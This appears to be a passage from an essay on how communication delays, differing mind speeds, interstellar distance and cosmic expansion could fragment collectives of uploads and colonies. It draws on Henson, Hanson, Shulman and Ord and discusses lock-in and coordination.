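The engineer Keith Henson expects such delays to divide fast uploads into many small cultures, and thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed. He assumes that members of one culture must be able to get an answer from each other within two seconds, as they experience it. At a million times human speed, they would have to live within about 300 metres of one another. If each upload ran on a 10-centimetre cube, and the cubes were arranged in a single layer so that water could cool them, a culture could have up to 28 million members. If the uploads ran ten times faster, the limit would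 fall to 280,000.

Hanson replies in *Henson On Ems* that human cultures stayed integrated when messages took weeks, and that the world still has many cultures even though we can all talk with little delay. He also points out that a mind running a million times faster should cost a million times as much to run, so uploads might not be able to afford that speed.

History supports Hanson on the first point. Even for Henson's uploads, which run a million times faster than humans, a message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take two or three days, much less than the Romans waited for news from Egypt. But disputes among fast minds could develop faster too. The Moscow coup of 1991 collapsed within three days. For the uploads, three days of experience would take about a quarter of a second, so a similar coup could be nearly over before the plotters heard any reaction from the other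 side of the planet.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a typical upload to run about a thousand times faster than a human. Two such uploads within 15 kilometres of each other could meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay. He expects most uploads to live in a few dense city-states. They would rarely travel in space, because a six-month trip to Mars would feel like 500 years to an upload that stayed awake.

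Differences in speed could divide even uploads that lived close together. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at levels, each about eight times faster than the one below, partly because minds that frequently talk to each other need similar speeds. Faster uploads would have higher status, so the levels would become social classes, and cities might have separate districts for different speeds. Faster uploads would tend to live in city centres, although the very fastest would often live on the outskirts.

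Differences in speed would complicate politics. An election that took one day at human speed would last almost three years for a typical upload. Members could temporarily speed up to attend a meeting, but would have to pay for the extra computing power. Hanson thinks giving faster uploads more votes might be feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. He also expects speed to strengthen central rulers, who could run faster than their subjects.

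Copies running at different speeds would also accumulate experience at different rates. In the earlier invented example of random drift, two copies at human speed were typically 4.9 units apart after a year. If one of them ran a thousand times faster, it would experience a thousand years in that year, and the typical gap would be about 110 units. A collective that wanted its copies to stay alike would need to schedule resets according to how much time each copy had experienced, rather than by calendar time.

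### Sending copies instead of orders

A government on Earth running at human speed could supervise a colony on Mars, because it would wait at most 45 minutes for a reply. It would wait about eight and a half years for a reply from a colony at the nearest star. If those colonists discovered that their power supply would fail in five years, they would have to decide what to do without an answer from Earth. The delay would prevent a joint decision, but it would not give the colonists a reason to want something different from what Earth wanted.

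Earth couldn't write instructions for every situation the colonists might face, but a copy of its decision-maker could work out what Earth would probably have ordered. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if every expedition had stable values, each could "stay true to the original" with no further contact. If two branches met again after developing different methods, they could settle their differences by rules agreed before they left.

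If the copies' goals really were stable and did not refer to the copy that held them, this would remove the usual danger of sending a governor with ambitions of his own. Loyal colonies could still fail to coordinate. Two might send settlers to the same star, or each might leave a dangerous asteroid for the other to deflect. Rules agreed in advance could prevent some of these mistakes, for example by assigning each colony its own region of space.

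Such colonies would agree with one another, but like Bostrom's like-minded cultures, they would not be a single political unit, because nobody could enforce a common decision on all of them.

Complete agreement would also become harder to preserve as the number of colonies grew. Suppose each colony has a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals for some long period, independently of the others. The chance that 10,000 colonies would all keep them is only about 1 in 22,000. For a million colonies to have a 99% chance of all keeping their goals, each one's risk of losing them would have to be about 1 in 100 million. In practice, copies share weaknesses, so their risks would be correlated. That would make it more likely that every colony kept its goals, but also that many lost them together.

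### When a frontier gets out of reach

A collective on one planet could send police to deal with a few disloyal members, but it might never catch them in interstellar space. Shulman therefore expects uploads to try to form a singleton before they disperse into space, because forming one afterwards would no longer be feasible. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a similar example of lock-in, in which many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

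Distance may pull a collective apart partly because those who get ahead are hard to catch. Hanson wrote on a mailing list in March 1998 that if colonists were already moving at the fastest speed they could sustain, the resources needed to catch any who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. To go faster, the pursuers would have to accept losing more ships than they could replace at each stop. If their fleet shrank by 10% from one stop to the next, they would need to start with about 38,000 ships to have one left after 100 stops.

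His correspondent, Wei Dai, suggested that other colonists in the same area would have to enforce the rules. A collective that had settled the whole region with loyal copies could rely on them to do this, so dispersal would not necessarily end its control. Its position would be much weaker if independent groups left first. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests that a dominant power may need to stop unauthorised space travel until its own colonists control all the resources within reach.

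### Competition among colonisers

Even if nearly all colonists had the same goals at first, competition could favour those whose goals changed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who settle a star, build up resources there and then send out "seeds", ships that can found colonies at other stars. He assumes that colonies can act independently, that their values vary or can change, and that whoever reaches an empty star first can keep it.

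If a colony launches N seeds and one in A founds a new colony, each colony produces N/A new ones. Waiting longer before launching increases N, and flying faster or farther increases A. If the seeds travel a distance x and a new generation starts every T years, the frontier advances at x/T. The lineage with the highest x/T that still keeps N/A at 1 or more will eventually lead the expansion.

Suppose seeds fly 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 100 years. A lineage that spends 100 years at each star advances 10 light years every 200 years. One that spends 50 years at each star advances the same distance every 150 years. After 30,000 years, the first has gone 1,500 light years and the second 2,000. As long as one seed per colony still succeeds on average, the faster lineage will take all the new stars. Hanson expects colonies at the very front to spend almost all their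 resources on expansion, with exactly one seed per colony succeeding.

This would be bad for a collective whose founders wanted something other than expansion. A single colony that changed its goals could start the process if its descendants spread faster than everyone else.

But colonists with other goals could also expand as fast as possible, and start pursuing those goals once no empty stars were left within reach. The instructions to do this would add very little to a ship's mass. Even if they slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, it would be only 0.01 light years behind after travelling 10 billion light years. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that competition would hardly favour some values over others if AI systems were equally good at practical tasks whatever their final goals. The colonists would still need to keep their goals through a very long race and resist spending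 resources on them too early.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's model has short distances between settlements, so selection has many chances to act. Crossing a billion light years in steps of 10 light years would take 100 million generations. There would be far fewer if ships flew directly to distant galaxies, as in the long-range model. *Space races* adds that this model was not designed to find the fastest strategy, and that competition might lead colonists to choose a different strategy.

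In a later paper, Hanson (2008) says that the colonists' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they agreed on who could settle which stars, and could enforce that agreement, colonists would gain little by hurrying. Selection is therefore most dangerous to a collective that has already lost control of its frontier.

### The limit set by cosmic expansion

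Over much longer periods, the expansion of space would separate even colonies that wanted to stay in touch. Gravity binds our galaxy to the 54 others in the Local Group, but the distances between such groups keep growing. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that in about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves the Local Group, not even light, will be able to reach another group.

For the most distant colonies, contact would end much sooner. A signal sent today could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. But a traveller at the speed of light could return or send a message home only from within half that distance, a region with about 2 billion galaxies. A collective that settled every galaxy it could reach would therefore never hear back from about 90% of them.

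Ord calls the time before the separation the "era of connection". He thinks a civilisation would need to keep its outposts' goals in harmony during this time, because a war or a harmful ideology could still spread between them. Neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before they lost contact. Afterwards, in the "era of isolation", a disaster in one group could not affect the others, and each outpost might have more freedom to run itself.

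A collective could wait a million years before setting out and lose access to only about 0.02% of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. It could use that time to test whether its members stayed loyal, provided that no rival left first.

This separation would be permanent, whereas parts of a polity that lose touch can usually reunite once contact resumes. Each group of galaxies would therefore have to govern itself, even if all of them still had the founders' goals. A collective that wanted to stay whole would have to live within a single group or cluster. The Virgo cluster, for example, has about 1,000 galaxies, but messages between them can take millions of years.

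Ord bases his limits on the assumption that dark energy, which makes the expansion of space accelerate, stays constant. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on this. If the acceleration eventually stopped, the groups of galaxies might never lose contact completely, though replies would take longer and longer to arrive.
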